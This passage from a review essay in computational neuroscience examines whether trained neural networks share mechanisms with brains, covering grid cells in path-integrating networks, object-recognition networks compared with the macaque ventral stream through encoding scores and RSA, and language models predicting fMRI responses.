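$$p(d) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

The first term is a bump of activity of width $\sigma_E$. The second term subtracts a wider bump of width $\sigma_I$. With suitable heights $\alpha_E$ and $\alpha_I$, the result is a peak surrounded by a ring of negative values.

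Sorscher and colleagues explain why this shape produces grids. The output units read the recurrent units through a weighted sum, so a recurrent unit is most useful if its map contains the spatial waves that are strongest in the targets. The strength of a wave depends on its frequency $k$, or how closely its crests are packed. If the two bumps have the same volume, the strength is proportional to

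$$e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2}$$

This is zero for a completely flat pattern ($k = 0$), rises to a maximum and then falls again. Setting the derivative to zero puts the maximum at

$$k^2 = \frac{2\ln(\sigma_I^2/\sigma_E^2)}{\sigma_I^2 - \sigma_E^2}$$

The target therefore sets a single spacing, which doubles when both widths double. A Gaussian bump without the subtraction sets no spacing, because its strongest wave is the flattest.

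Waves at the best frequency are equally useful in every direction, but the ban on negative activity favours combining three waves whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Three such waves of height 1 add up to a hexagonal lattice with values between −1.5 and 3, whereas two at right angles add up to a square lattice with values between −2 and 2. The hexagonal lattice therefore needs less correction to remove its negative values. Sorscher and colleagues prove more generally that a penalty on negative activity favours such triples.

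This argument does not involve velocity. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that a network can develop grids without path integration, and they reproduced an earlier model that does so. They claim that path integration leads to grids under certain constraints, but they do not claim that grids prove path integration. A reader of the highlight could still easily conclude that the task itself had produced the hexagonal grids.

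### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often path integration leads to grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks with four recurrent designs and a range of unit functions, training methods and targets. A network passed if its average error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 metres square. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

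Most networks learned the task, but few had grid-like units. Grids did not develop in networks trained to output $x$ and $y$ coordinates, a distance and an angle, or plain Gaussian bumps. They depended on a target called a difference of softmaxes, which scales a narrow bump and a wide bump so that each one's values across all the output units add up to 1, then subtracts the wide bump from the narrow one.

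The scaling of the two bumps affects whether networks develop grids. Schaeffer and colleagues discovered that earlier papers described bumps of equal height, while the papers' code used softmaxes. Bumps of equal height cancel at the centre, and because the negative one is wider, the result has a dip around the preferred place and no peak. Networks trained on this version didn't develop grids. The softmax scaling makes the wide bump lower, which leaves a peak with a negative surround.

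The small share of networks with grids depends on which settings the researchers chose to try, so we can't infer from it how likely grids are in general. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, which should have made grids more common. The comparison between targets is more informative because it shows that path integration alone is not enough to produce grids, since many networks performed the task well without them.

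When grids did appear, almost every network developed a single module, while a rat has several. The spacing of that module rose with the width $\sigma_E$ the experimenter chose, as the formula above predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such numbers come from the programmer's settings, so they cannot serve as predictions about the brain. These numbers include the ratio between the spacings of a rat's modules, which DeepMind's system had seemed to predict.

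### The replies

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results agreed with their theory, because grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and are absent when it predicts they should be. This is a fair answer to the charge that the grids were a fluke, since a theory that predicts which targets will produce grids is better than a list of settings that happened to succeed.

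The critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). They said their complaint was that researchers had chosen targets that contain the grid's spacing and then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration, and that they had never objected to tuning itself. In their view, the theory describes the waves in the targets and explains neither path integration nor recurrent networks.

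They also reported new tests of the theory's predictions:

- The theory says which differences of Gaussians should give grids. Outside that range the networks had none, as predicted. But inside it most networks had none either. In one search of 1,086 runs, a single run did better than the softmax target, and two runs with identical settings but different random starts did not.
- Preventing negative activity should favour hexagonal lattices over square ones. It raised the scores for hexagons, but it raised the scores for squares by more, in the same networks.
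- Sorscher and colleagues had shown that grids survive changes in the target's width between 11 and 13 cm. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied it from 8 to 20 cm, in networks of the same size, grids often disappeared.
- Sorscher and colleagues had released code in which plain Gaussian targets gave square lattices. These disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced dropout, the random silencing of units during training, although the networks still tracked position well.

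The theory therefore seems right about what a target must contain, but it is not enough to predict whether training will find the expected solution. The networks' grids are a real consequence of the training objective, but that objective included a feature that researchers had adopted after earlier work showed that it produces grids. The hexagons are therefore poor evidence that path integration explains grid cells. There is also little independent reason to choose this target, since the firing fields of real place cells vary in size and lack the target's negative surround.

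### What path integration contributes

Dorrell and Whittington are less troubled by the need for particular settings, because the brain might use those settings. They have two other objections to explaining grids by the target alone. First, plain Gaussian bumps fit real place cells better than a difference of Gaussians does. Second, without path integration, the theory produces units whose lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, whereas the lattices in a rat's module point in nearly the same direction.

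When a network also has to path-integrate, its lattices align. Path integration may therefore explain why the grid cells in a module share an orientation, but it does not explain the hexagonal pattern. Researchers who debate whether single units look like grid cells tend to miss this useful result. If the only aim were to encode position efficiently, identical lattices would be a poor choice, because two places that produced the same response in one cell would do so in every other cell in the module.

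The number of modules seems to depend on how the rest of the system reads the code. In the corridor example, suppose a downstream cell should respond only at position 7. It adds up the activity of the two module cells that are active there and gets 2, but it also gets 1 at positions 1, 3, 4, 10 and 11, where one of the two is active. A linear readout can't remove those partial responses, but a cell with a threshold above 1 can. Several modules are therefore much more useful to a nonlinear readout than to a linear one.

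Dorrell and Whittington tested this by optimising small populations of nonnegative units under different requirements. For the nonlinear case they used an objective that stops rewarding the separation of two positions once their codes are far enough apart, so that effort goes to the positions that are still easily confused. With few units, the best codes were:

| Objective | No path integration | Path integration |
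|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

When there were more units than positions to distinguish, place cells were best in every case. The review therefore concludes that grid modules result from path integration, a position code that a nonlinear readout can decode, and biological limits such as low, nonnegative activity. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models, their own and one by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which several modules emerge without being built in. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their networks after criticising the earlier ones.

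This is the most convincing account so far of why grid cells might exist, but it isn't free of the original problem. One reviewer pointed out that researchers often use a model to support a hypothesis about function while also choosing the parameters that make grids appear. Another suggested that the multiple modules may need a different explanation, rather than one more requirement. Dorrell and Whittington replied that nearly all theories have parameters and that researchers should judge a theory by what it goes on to predict. Their own theory has some success here, for example in predicting small differences in orientation between modules that fit the measurements.

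### How the brain probably moves its bump

The leading account of how grid cells in the brain track position is that they form a continuous attractor network, which stores a position as a bump of activity and moves the bump when the animal moves. The easiest case to follow is a network that tracks the direction an animal faces, in which the cells form a ring.

1. Cells close together on the ring excite each other and inhibit those further away. This keeps one bump of activity going, and while the animal is still the bump stays where it is.
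2. Each ring cell excites two partner cells. Both have the same preferred direction as the ring cell, but one is also tuned to left turns and the other to right turns.
3. The partner cells send signals back to the ring, displaced by a small step. Right-turn partners excite the cells slightly to the right of their own position, and left-turn partners those slightly to the left.
4. When the animal turns right, the right-turn partners become more active than the left-turn ones. They excite the right edge of the bump, so the bump moves to the right. A faster turn moves it faster.

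Researchers have found such a circuit in fruit flies. To track position on a floor, the model replaces the ring with a sheet of cells whose opposite edges are joined, forming a torus, or doughnut shape. The partners are tuned to movement in different directions across the floor. As a rat crosses a room, the bump travels over the sheet and repeatedly returns to the same cells, so each cell fires at regular intervals across the floor and its firing fields form a lattice.

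The partner cells in this model are tuned exactly like conjunctive cells: they fire in a grid pattern, but only for one direction. Dorrell and Whittington also cite work by Vollan and colleagues, who used spike timing to estimate connections between layers of the entorhinal cortex. The estimated connections had the displacement that the model requires. This evidence is stronger than any available for high-low frequency detectors or concept cells because it concerns mechanism as well as tuning, although the connections were inferred from correlated firing rather than traced directly.

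### How trained networks do it

The trained networks seem to rely on different cells. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network of Sorscher and colleagues' type in three simulated environments, grouped its 4,096 units by their activity, and looked for a group that formed a torus. They found one with 604 units, most of them band-like, meaning they responded in parallel stripes across the floor. Only 56 of these were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

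Schøyen and colleagues removed units to see which ones the network needed. Removing the best grid units hurt path integration about as much as removing units at random. Removing band-like units hurt it much more, and with 200 of them removed, the network could hardly track position.

In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu and colleagues (2025) traced the flow of information by cutting connections between groups of units. Velocity signals went first to the band units, which worked together with the grid units, and the grid units passed the position to the output.

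1. The network splits the velocity $\mathbf{v}$ into components along a few fixed directions. The component along direction $\mathbf{e}_s$ is $v_s = \mathbf{e}_s \cdot \mathbf{v}$. If the animal moves 10 cm at 60 degrees to that direction, it has moved 5 cm along it.
2. Each direction has its own ring of band units, and $v_s$ moves a bump of activity around the ring. Sideways movement leaves the bump where it is, so each unit responds along a whole stripe.
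3. Grid units combine signals from bands in different directions. They respond where the stripes cross, and with suitable angles those crossings form a hexagonal lattice.
4. The output units read the position from the grid units.

The trained networks and the brain model use different cells for path integration. In the brain model, conjunctive cells push a bump of activity across a two-dimensional sheet of grid cells, so path integration fails without the grid cells. In the trained networks, band units integrate along separate directions, and the grid pattern comes afterwards. Dorrell and Whittington attribute the grid pattern to the training objective, which specifically favours it, and conclude that the network "can path-integrate without the grid cells". None of the trained networks they reviewed was reported to use conjunctive grid cells.

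Sorscher and colleagues also removed units from their network, but their result points the other way. The network did significantly worse without its best grid units and only slightly worse without its least grid-like ones. The two studies may conflict partly because they used different comparisons. Removing grid units did harm in both, but Schøyen and colleagues compared that harm with the harm from removing random units, which included some band units. That doesn't explain everything, since I would expect many band units to have low grid scores. Schøyen and colleagues' test seems more informative to me because it removed band units as a group, and later work by Chu and colleagues supports its result. Running the same test on Sorscher and colleagues' original networks would help to settle the matter.

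Training probably produces bands because they need fewer cells. To distinguish $n$ positions along each side of a square, a sheet of cells needs about $n^2$ cells, while two rings need only about $2n$. Chu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, compared simulated circuits of equal size. A circuit with only grid cells needed 900 cells to come close to the accuracy that a band circuit reached with 225.

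They propose that grid cells instead provide a map of distances. In a separate experiment, they gave networks positions directly, with no velocity, and trained them so that the distance between their activity patterns for two nearby positions matched the distance between those positions in space. The networks tended to develop hexagonal grids when they had to preserve straight-line distance, and bands when they had to preserve distance along two perpendicular axes, as if walking along city blocks. Grid cells could therefore plausibly be useful for representing distance even if they don't integrate velocity. But Dorrell and Whittington show that a similar distance objective selects a preferred spacing much as the difference of Gaussians does, and that it also fails to align the grids in a module.

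### A shared task with several solutions

Grid cells show that a shared task, which Cao and Yamins require before any comparison, does not guarantee a shared mechanism. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that performs path integration in an empty square without grid cells, so the task evidently has several workable solutions. This is compatible with the contravariance principle, which predicts that hard tasks lead to similar solutions, because tracking a clean velocity signal across an empty floor may be too easy. A real rat also has to correct its errors using landmarks, remember many places and find food.

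How different the two mechanisms are depends partly on the level of description. Both move bumps of activity in response to velocity. Sorscher and colleagues found that the combined activity of all the units in their trained network behaves much like that of a hand-built attractor, with velocity signals pushing it around a torus in the right direction. But the hand-built network does this with distinct groups of units whose connections are displaced in different directions, and the trained network has no such groups. A researcher therefore can't use the shared torus to predict what silencing a particular kind of cell would do to a rat.

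Predicting the activity of real neurons didn't reveal the difference either. Sorscher and colleagues used weighted sums of their network's units to predict the spatial maps of 778 neurons recorded in the rat's entorhinal cortex. The predictions were nearly as good as those made from another animal's neurons. But random maps with the same average and correlations between places worked about as well, and so did DeepMind's network, whose supposed grid cells had scored no better than noise.

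The brain may use both mechanisms. Experimenters have reported band-like cells in and near the rat's entorhinal cortex, though Cueva and Wei note that the recorded stripes are less clear than those in their network. Chu and colleagues suggest that these cells integrate velocity in the brain as well, which would challenge the standard view of grid cells. If conjunctive cells move the bump, silencing them should stop the grid cells from tracking an animal's position in the dark, even with the band-like cells intact, whereas silencing the band-like cells should have that effect if they integrate velocity. The experiment would be difficult because the cell types are mixed in the same tissue and researchers still struggle to switch off grid cells without disturbing neighbouring cells.

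## Object recognition networks and the primate visual system

Tracking position across an empty floor may be so easy that a network and a rat can do it in different ways. Recognising objects is much harder, because the image of a chair or a face changes with its position, size, angle and lighting. It is also the task on which researchers have gone furthest in first matching what networks and brains do, then comparing their parts. Networks that are good at recognising objects predict activity in the monkey visual system much better than earlier models did, but researchers disagree about whether this means that networks and monkeys recognise objects in the same way.

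### From recognition to prediction

The brain areas that matter most for recognising objects make up the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). By the early 2010s neuroscientists could predict the responses of V1 neurons fairly well, but they had much less success with V4 and IT. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) started instead by looking for networks that were good at recognising objects, and then asked whether those networks resembled the brain.

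The team recorded from 168 sites in the IT of two macaques while the animals looked at 5,760 images of computer-modeled animals, cars, faces and other objects. The objects varied in position, size and angle and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers then tested nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks with random weights on the same images. The networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers. The team chose one group of settings at random, then searched for a second group that made networks good at recognition and a third that made them good at predicting IT responses.

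In all three groups, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 for the random group and 0.78 for the group selected for recognition. The best networks selected for recognition predicted IT responses as well as those selected to predict them, although their selection used no brain data.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network, optimised on objects and backgrounds different from those in the test images, that matched human accuracy on the test images. Its last layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer before it predicted V4 best, at 51.7%.

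The researchers tested whether knowing an object's category was enough to predict IT this well, using a hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels. This model predicted IT better than chance but much worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. The network therefore shares more with these areas than category information. The test doesn't show how many other networks would predict these areas equally well, which later became the main problem.

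### How to compute an encoding score

In 2018 Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, in *Brain-Score*, turned such comparisons into a public ranking. It relies on an encoding score, which measures how well a network's internal activity predicts brain responses. People often call any such measure a brain score, whether or not it comes from the platform. The usual calculation has four steps:

1. **Features.** Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network. They average each recording site's response over many presentations, and list the outputs of the units in one layer of the network.
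2. **Regression.** Using some of the images, they find the weighted sum of unit outputs that best fits the site's responses.
3. **Held-out images.** They use the same weights to predict responses to the remaining images, and calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded responses.
4. **Noise ceiling.** They divide this correlation by the highest one that a perfect model could reach, given that the site responds slightly differently each time it sees the same image.

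Suppose that a layer has two units, and that their outputs for three training images are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If a site responds with 2, 1 and 3 spikes, weights of 2 and 1 fit perfectly. The researchers then apply these weights to four new images:

| Unit outputs | Predicted spikes | Recorded spikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 2, 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3, 2 | 8 | 9 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.8. To find the noise ceiling, the researchers split the repeated presentations into two halves and correlate the site's average responses in each. Suppose this correlation is $r = 0.68$. Each half has half the data, so a standard correction, $2r/(1+r)$, gives a reliability of 0.81 for the full average. A perfect model's correlation with that average would be $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. Dividing 0.8 by 0.9 gives a final score of 0.89.

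Some researchers square the correlation, so 0.89 becomes 79% of the explainable variation. Scores from different papers can therefore look further apart than they are. For example, the 48.5% that Yamins and colleagues reported for IT corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70.

An encoding score does not measure the parts of the network that the regression does not use. If a layer contained a thousand extra units unlike anything in the brain, the regression could give them weights near zero and the score would barely change. The score also does not depend on how the network or the animal produces its responses. Finally, the regression can undo rotations of the kind described for concept neurons, so the score does not reflect them.

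The original Brain-Score was the average of three scores, one each for V4, IT and behaviour. The behavioural score compared each network's pattern of difficulty with that of 1,472 people, who saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. Because people make mistakes, a network that made none would not get a perfect score. DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 topped the first ranking, but no network predicted all of the reliable variation in the data. According to MIT's *Brain-Score* page, the platform now covers dozens of datasets, including some on language.

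### Comparing distances instead

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network layer with a brain area without using regression. For every pair of images, researchers calculate how different the brain area's responses are, often as one minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. They do the same for the network layer, then correlate the two lists of differences.

The example below shows how this works with three images. Network 1 represents the two faces similarly and the car differently, much as the brain area does. Network 2 has the same three distances between images, but in a different order.

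| Pair of images | Brain area | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A and face B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Face A and car | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Face B and car | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Network 1 has a correlation of 0.99 with the brain area, and network 2 has a correlation of exactly 0.

RSA fits no weights, so it penalises a network for emphasising the wrong things, which an encoding score does not. But it can also penalise differences that don't affect what a system can do. Suppose one unit distinguishes faces from cars and another distinguishes large objects from small ones. If the network contained nine copies of the size unit, a difference in size would count three times as much as a difference in category, even though the copies would add no information. Yamins and Nayebi prove that such duplication can make the RSA results of two functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily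 different. Electrodes that sample an area unevenly can have a similar effect. Like the encoding score, RSA also can't detect rotations or show how a system computes its responses.

The two methods agree only moderately on which networks are most like the brain. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison by Ansh Soni and colleagues in which scores from RSA and linear prediction correlated at 0.73 across many models. Yamins and colleagues also used RSA in 2014 and found that their network matched IT almost as well as the noise allowed. But they applied RSA to the regression's predicted responses, so the result was not an independent check on the regression.

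### Why a hard task might have few solutions

Schrimpf and colleagues based their ranking on the premise that the networks most functionally similar to the brain "will contain mechanisms that are most like those used by the brain". Cao and Yamins argue for this premise with their contravariance principle.

Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second. In this sense, sorting natural photographs into 1,000 categories is presumably harder than telling a circle from a square on a grey background. A system that only counts corners can do the second task but not the first. The solutions to the harder task are therefore a subset of the solutions to the easier one, which is why they expect solutions to hard tasks to be alike.

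Cao and Yamins add an argument that philosophers have long used to defend science in general. There are far more ways to be wrong about how IT neurons respond to new images than to be right, so a network not trained on brain data would be very unlikely to predict those responses unless it had something important in common with the brain. They compare this with the discovery of the structure of DNA, where only a molecule much like the proposed model was likely to produce the observed X-ray pattern.

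Neuroscientists often simplify a task so that they can study it fully. Based on the principle, Cao and Yamins advise against this when comparing brains with networks, because a simplified task may have many unrelated solutions.

Cao and Yamins call their principle a tautology, and it follows from their definition that a harder task has no more solutions than an easier one. But a smaller set of solutions is not always more uniform. If the solutions to an easy task lie at 1, 2, 3 and 100, a harder task might eliminate 2 and 3, leaving 1 and 100, which are still far apart. Showing that solutions to hard tasks are alike therefore takes evidence, or a theorem with further assumptions, like the one by Yamins and Nayebi. The definition also leaves many tasks unranked. For example, neither chess nor face recognition is harder than the other, because a program that does one can't do the other.

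The number of solutions also depends on the network, since a larger one can usually do a task in more ways. Cao and Yamins suggest that their approach works best when a network is only just large enough for its task. Most vision networks have become much larger since then. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a large network doesn't necessarily have spare capacity, because it may use most of its units on a broad task, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured this properly. Cao and Yamins also accept that some features of the brain may be accidents of evolutionary history. If so, no task would lead a network to develop them.

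### Whether the task is the same

The monkeys in these experiments looked passively at images, each shown for a tenth of a second, and did not have to identify the objects. Nobody had taught them the categories that the networks learned. The claim that the networks and the brain share a task is therefore about what the ventral stream evolved to do, and the networks' recognition task is a proxy for that.

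If the claim is right, a network's resemblance to the ventral stream should depend on what it learned to do. Some evidence supports this. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on many different tasks with neurons in V1 and V4. In most of the networks, V4 matched a later layer than V1, consistent with their order in the brain. But both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the right order. They also matched the same layer in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points.

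Other results count against the claim. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second videos. Models from the V-JEPA 2 family, which learn from video without object labels, had the highest overall scores. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and VGGT, which works out the three-dimensional structure of a scene, scored nearly as high. In a 2024 study of brain scans, Colin Conwell and colleagues also found that networks with very different architectures scored about the same. A varied set of training images improved scores most consistently.

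If networks trained for such different purposes fit the visual cortex about equally well, we can't tell from a high score which purpose shaped the cortex. All these networks probably have to represent objects in some way, but we can infer little about mechanism from such a broad shared task. Höfling and colleagues suggest instead that natural scenes have strong regularities that any good visual system will represent. Moderate scores may reflect these general-purpose features more than a shared way of recognising objects.

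Linear prediction also seems to be a poor guide to which part of the brain a network resembles. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compares standard vision models with three pathways in the human brain: the ventral, dorsal and lateral streams. The last two do rather different jobs from recognising objects. The table shows the correlations for trained and untrained networks, and a stricter measure that is sensitive to rotation.

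| Pathway | Linear prediction, trained | Linear prediction, untrained | Stricter measure, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral | 0.180 | 0.091 | 0.187 |
| Lateral | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.047 |
| Dorsal | 0.232 | 0.120 | 0.058 |

The networks resemble the dorsal stream most when compared by linear prediction, but they clearly resemble the ventral stream most under the stricter measure, which fits the idea of a shared function much better. The argument from coincidence is also weaker because untrained networks reach about half the correlation of trained ones.

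### How similar the solutions are

Artificial networks allow a more direct test of the contravariance principle, because researchers can train many of them on one task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions to the same task. Activity recorded during the trained task only partly predicted which solution a network had learned. Neuroscientists usually have only such recordings, so they may be unable to tell which solution a brain uses.

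The principle allows for this if the tasks are easy, and there is evidence that difficulty matters. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks gave separately trained recurrent networks more similar patterns of activity over time but more different weights. "Similar" could therefore mean that two systems go through the same sequence of states without having similar connections.

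Imran Thobani and colleagues (2025) compared image networks that had the same design and training images but different random starting weights. A linear map predicted one network's activity from another's quite well before each layer applied its nonlinear function, but much less well afterwards. The match recovered at the next weighted sum and fell again, layer after layer. Yamins and Nayebi think that the nonlinear step adds details specific to each network, and that the next set of weights removes them because the task doesn't need them.

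So even networks that are as similar as researchers can make them match better at some stages than at others. A neuron sends spikes after its own nonlinear processing, so spikes may be closer to the stage where the networks matched less well. If so, a mediocre score could underestimate how similar a network and a brain are.

### Photographs and controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the best-known case against reading high scores as evidence of shared mechanisms, in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022). They mainly object that benchmarks use images in which many properties vary together. In ordinary photographs, for example, cats have both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network that recognises cats by their fur could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to their shape. Testing on held-out photographs wouldn't expose the difference,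 because shape and fur go together in those too.

Psychologists deal with this problem by changing one property at a time. In a well-known experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually classified the pictures by shape, while standard networks usually classified them by texture. Bowers and colleagues reviewed many psychological findings and concluded that networks account for almost none of them. They want modellers to explain such experiments instead of competing for the best predictions.

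The Transmitter's *Trading places* uses the drug L-DOPA to illustrate the same problem. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict which patients will improve, but treating a headache would not change the disease. Similarly, a network feature can predict a neuron's responses without playing the same role as anything that drives them.

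The journal published many replies alongside the article. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues objected that the critics had offered no better model. They argued that researchers should add controlled experiments to public benchmarks and test every model on them, instead of explaining each finding with a separate model. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, a network's reliance on texture is evidence against that network and its training, and another network may do better.

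In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks would be important for modelling vision, but still objected to how researchers judge the networks' resemblance to the brain. Both replies are reasonable defences of using networks to study vision, but neither shows that a high score on ordinary photographs is good evidence of a shared mechanism. Researchers who propose adding controlled experiments to benchmarks partly concede this.

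### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Better object recognition has not reliably made networks better models of the visual cortex. The relationship between the two had already begun to weaken by the first Brain-Score ranking. Accuracy on the ImageNet photographs had a correlation of 0.92 with Brain-Score across a range of networks that included weak ones, but there was no significant correlation among networks with at least 70% accuracy. The two most accurate networks also predicted human errors considerably worse than the older ResNet-101 did.

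Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks had become worse at predicting IT as their accuracy on ImageNet increased. In 2025 Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre generalised the argument in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. Serre and Pavlick suggest that this may be because engineers improve networks by adding data and computing power, while brains developed under evolutionary constraints that this process does not imitate. They describe a network that predicted the orbits of planets accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that it had not learned the law behind the orbits.

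In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested more than 600 models on eight datasets, including electrode recordings from macaques and several kinds of human brain measurement. Scores rose with more training data and computing power, then levelled off on every dataset instead of declining. Since this study covers many more kinds of data, a plateau seems the better general description, although scores may still fall on particular recordings.

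Architecture mattered most when training was limited. After very little training, CORnet-S, whose design borrows from the brain, did well and transformers did badly. With more training the gap closed, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. Different architectures converge on similar scores, as the contravariance principle predicts. But similar scores are weaker evidence for the principle than similar solutions would be, since two networks can fail to explain the same amount of brain activity but differ in which parts they fail to explain.

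Gokce and colleagues found two ways to raise scores past the plateau. Training a network partly on brain recordings raised its scores moderately, even on other datasets, which suggests that recognition training alone does not capture some feature of the visual cortex that many brains share. The largest gains came from giving the regression more brain data to fit. A score therefore depends partly on how much data the experimenters recorded, so a low score may be due to a short experiment as well as a poor model.

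### Another animal as the standard

Measuring a network against the noise ceiling compares it with a perfect predictor, but no animal's brain predicts another's perfectly. Suppose a site's ceiling is 0.9, a network scores 0.6, and a second monkey's IT scores 0.75. The network reaches 67% of the ceiling but 80% of the second monkey's score. The second figure is more relevant to whether the network resembles a monkey's IT as closely as another monkey's IT does.

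Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2025) propose such a standard, called the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if its behaviour and internal activity resemble a brain's as closely as one brain's resemble another's. Thobani and colleagues also use comparisons between animals to choose the method, looking for the strictest kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's activity from another's. They then use that mapping to predict the brain from the model and the model from the brain. In the second direction, model units with no counterpart in the brain lower the score, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the ordinary encoding score.

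Höfling and colleagues applied the between-brain standard to their 47 models. With linear prediction, the best models matched or exceeded the similarity between two people in almost every visual area, but with RSA they did not. The linear result may be less impressive than it sounds, because a scan of one person is noisy and so predicts another person's scan poorly, whereas a network's activity contains no measurement noise. The standard was considerably higher when the researchers used the average of the other nine people instead of a single person.

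They therefore added a test that uses the relations between brain areas. V1 in one person predicts V1 in another person well and distant areas less well, and this pattern is stable across people. Suppose that V1 scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 when predicting V1 and two more distant areas of another brain, while a network layer scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on the same areas. The layer is a poor model of V1 because it predicts all three areas about equally well. On this test every model did worse than a human brain, and models with nearly equal ordinary scores got very different results. The V-JEPA models did badly for most areas, although they had the highest overall scores.

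This result fits Höfling and colleagues' distinction between a tool that predicts the brain and a model of how it works. But even a realistic pattern would only show that a network's layers are related to brain areas in the right way. The researchers also compared the patterns with the physical connections between areas and found better-than-chance agreement in only six of 19 areas. It is therefore unclear how much the test reveals about circuits.

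### Assigning parts before the test

Most of these comparisons match each brain area to the model layer that best fits its data. Höfling and colleagues, for example, tried up to 15 layers of each model and kept the best fit. Yamins and Nayebi note that in some of the top models on Brain-Score, this method matches V2 to a later layer than V4, which reverses their order in the brain. They blame the small dataset used to choose the layers for V1 and V2, which has only 135 images.

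Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, argue that neuroscientists need an explicit mapping from each component of a network to a brain area or process, such as V4 or the feedback from later areas to earlier ones. AI researchers can explain a network by showing how its components contribute to its output, but without this mapping, such an explanation may explain nothing about the brain.

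CORnet-S partly meets this demand because its designers assigned its four parts to V1, V2, V4 and IT in advance, which makes the model easier to refute. Its V4 part should predict V4 responses better than its other parts do, and disabling that part should cause the same kinds of mistakes as silencing V4 in a monkey. An encoding score can test the first prediction, but testing the second requires intervening in both the model and the monkey's brain.

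## Language models and the human language areas

Researchers can silence part of a monkey's visual cortex, but they have to study language in people, whose brains they can rarely intervene in. Comparisons between language models and brains therefore rely heavily on encoding scores, which measure how well a network's activity predicts brain responses. By 2021 these scores were high enough for some neuroscientists to conclude that predicting upcoming words is central to how people understand language, as it is to how language models learn. Later studies traced much of the score to simpler causes. The rest seems to reflect information that models and brains share more than similarities in how they process it.

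### Reading in a scanner

In the basic experiment, researchers record a person's brain activity while the person reads or listens to a text, and they run a language model on the same text. They then calculate encoding scores for the model's layers much as in studies of vision, fitting the prediction on part of the text and testing it on the rest.

Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. These changes peak about six seconds after the words that cause them, and a scan often takes two seconds, long enough for several words. The model produces a list of numbers for each token. To get one list per scan, researchers may add the tokens' lists together, average them, or keep only the last token's list.

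In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested how well 43 models could predict three sets of recordings from the language areas, which respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. The best model was GPT2-XL, a transformer that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word. In one dataset, it explained all the variation that was not due to noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better. Even transformers with random weights did surprisingly well.

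The researchers concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". On this reading, the model and the brain resemble each other because both predict upcoming words. The success of untrained transformers suggested that the architecture itself might be somewhat brain-like.

Even if the correlation is real, it doesn't show that the brain predicts the next word. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) offer another explanation. A model has to discover many features of language to predict words well, and those features may also be useful for other tasks, such as translation. A brain could therefore represent them without ever predicting the next word.

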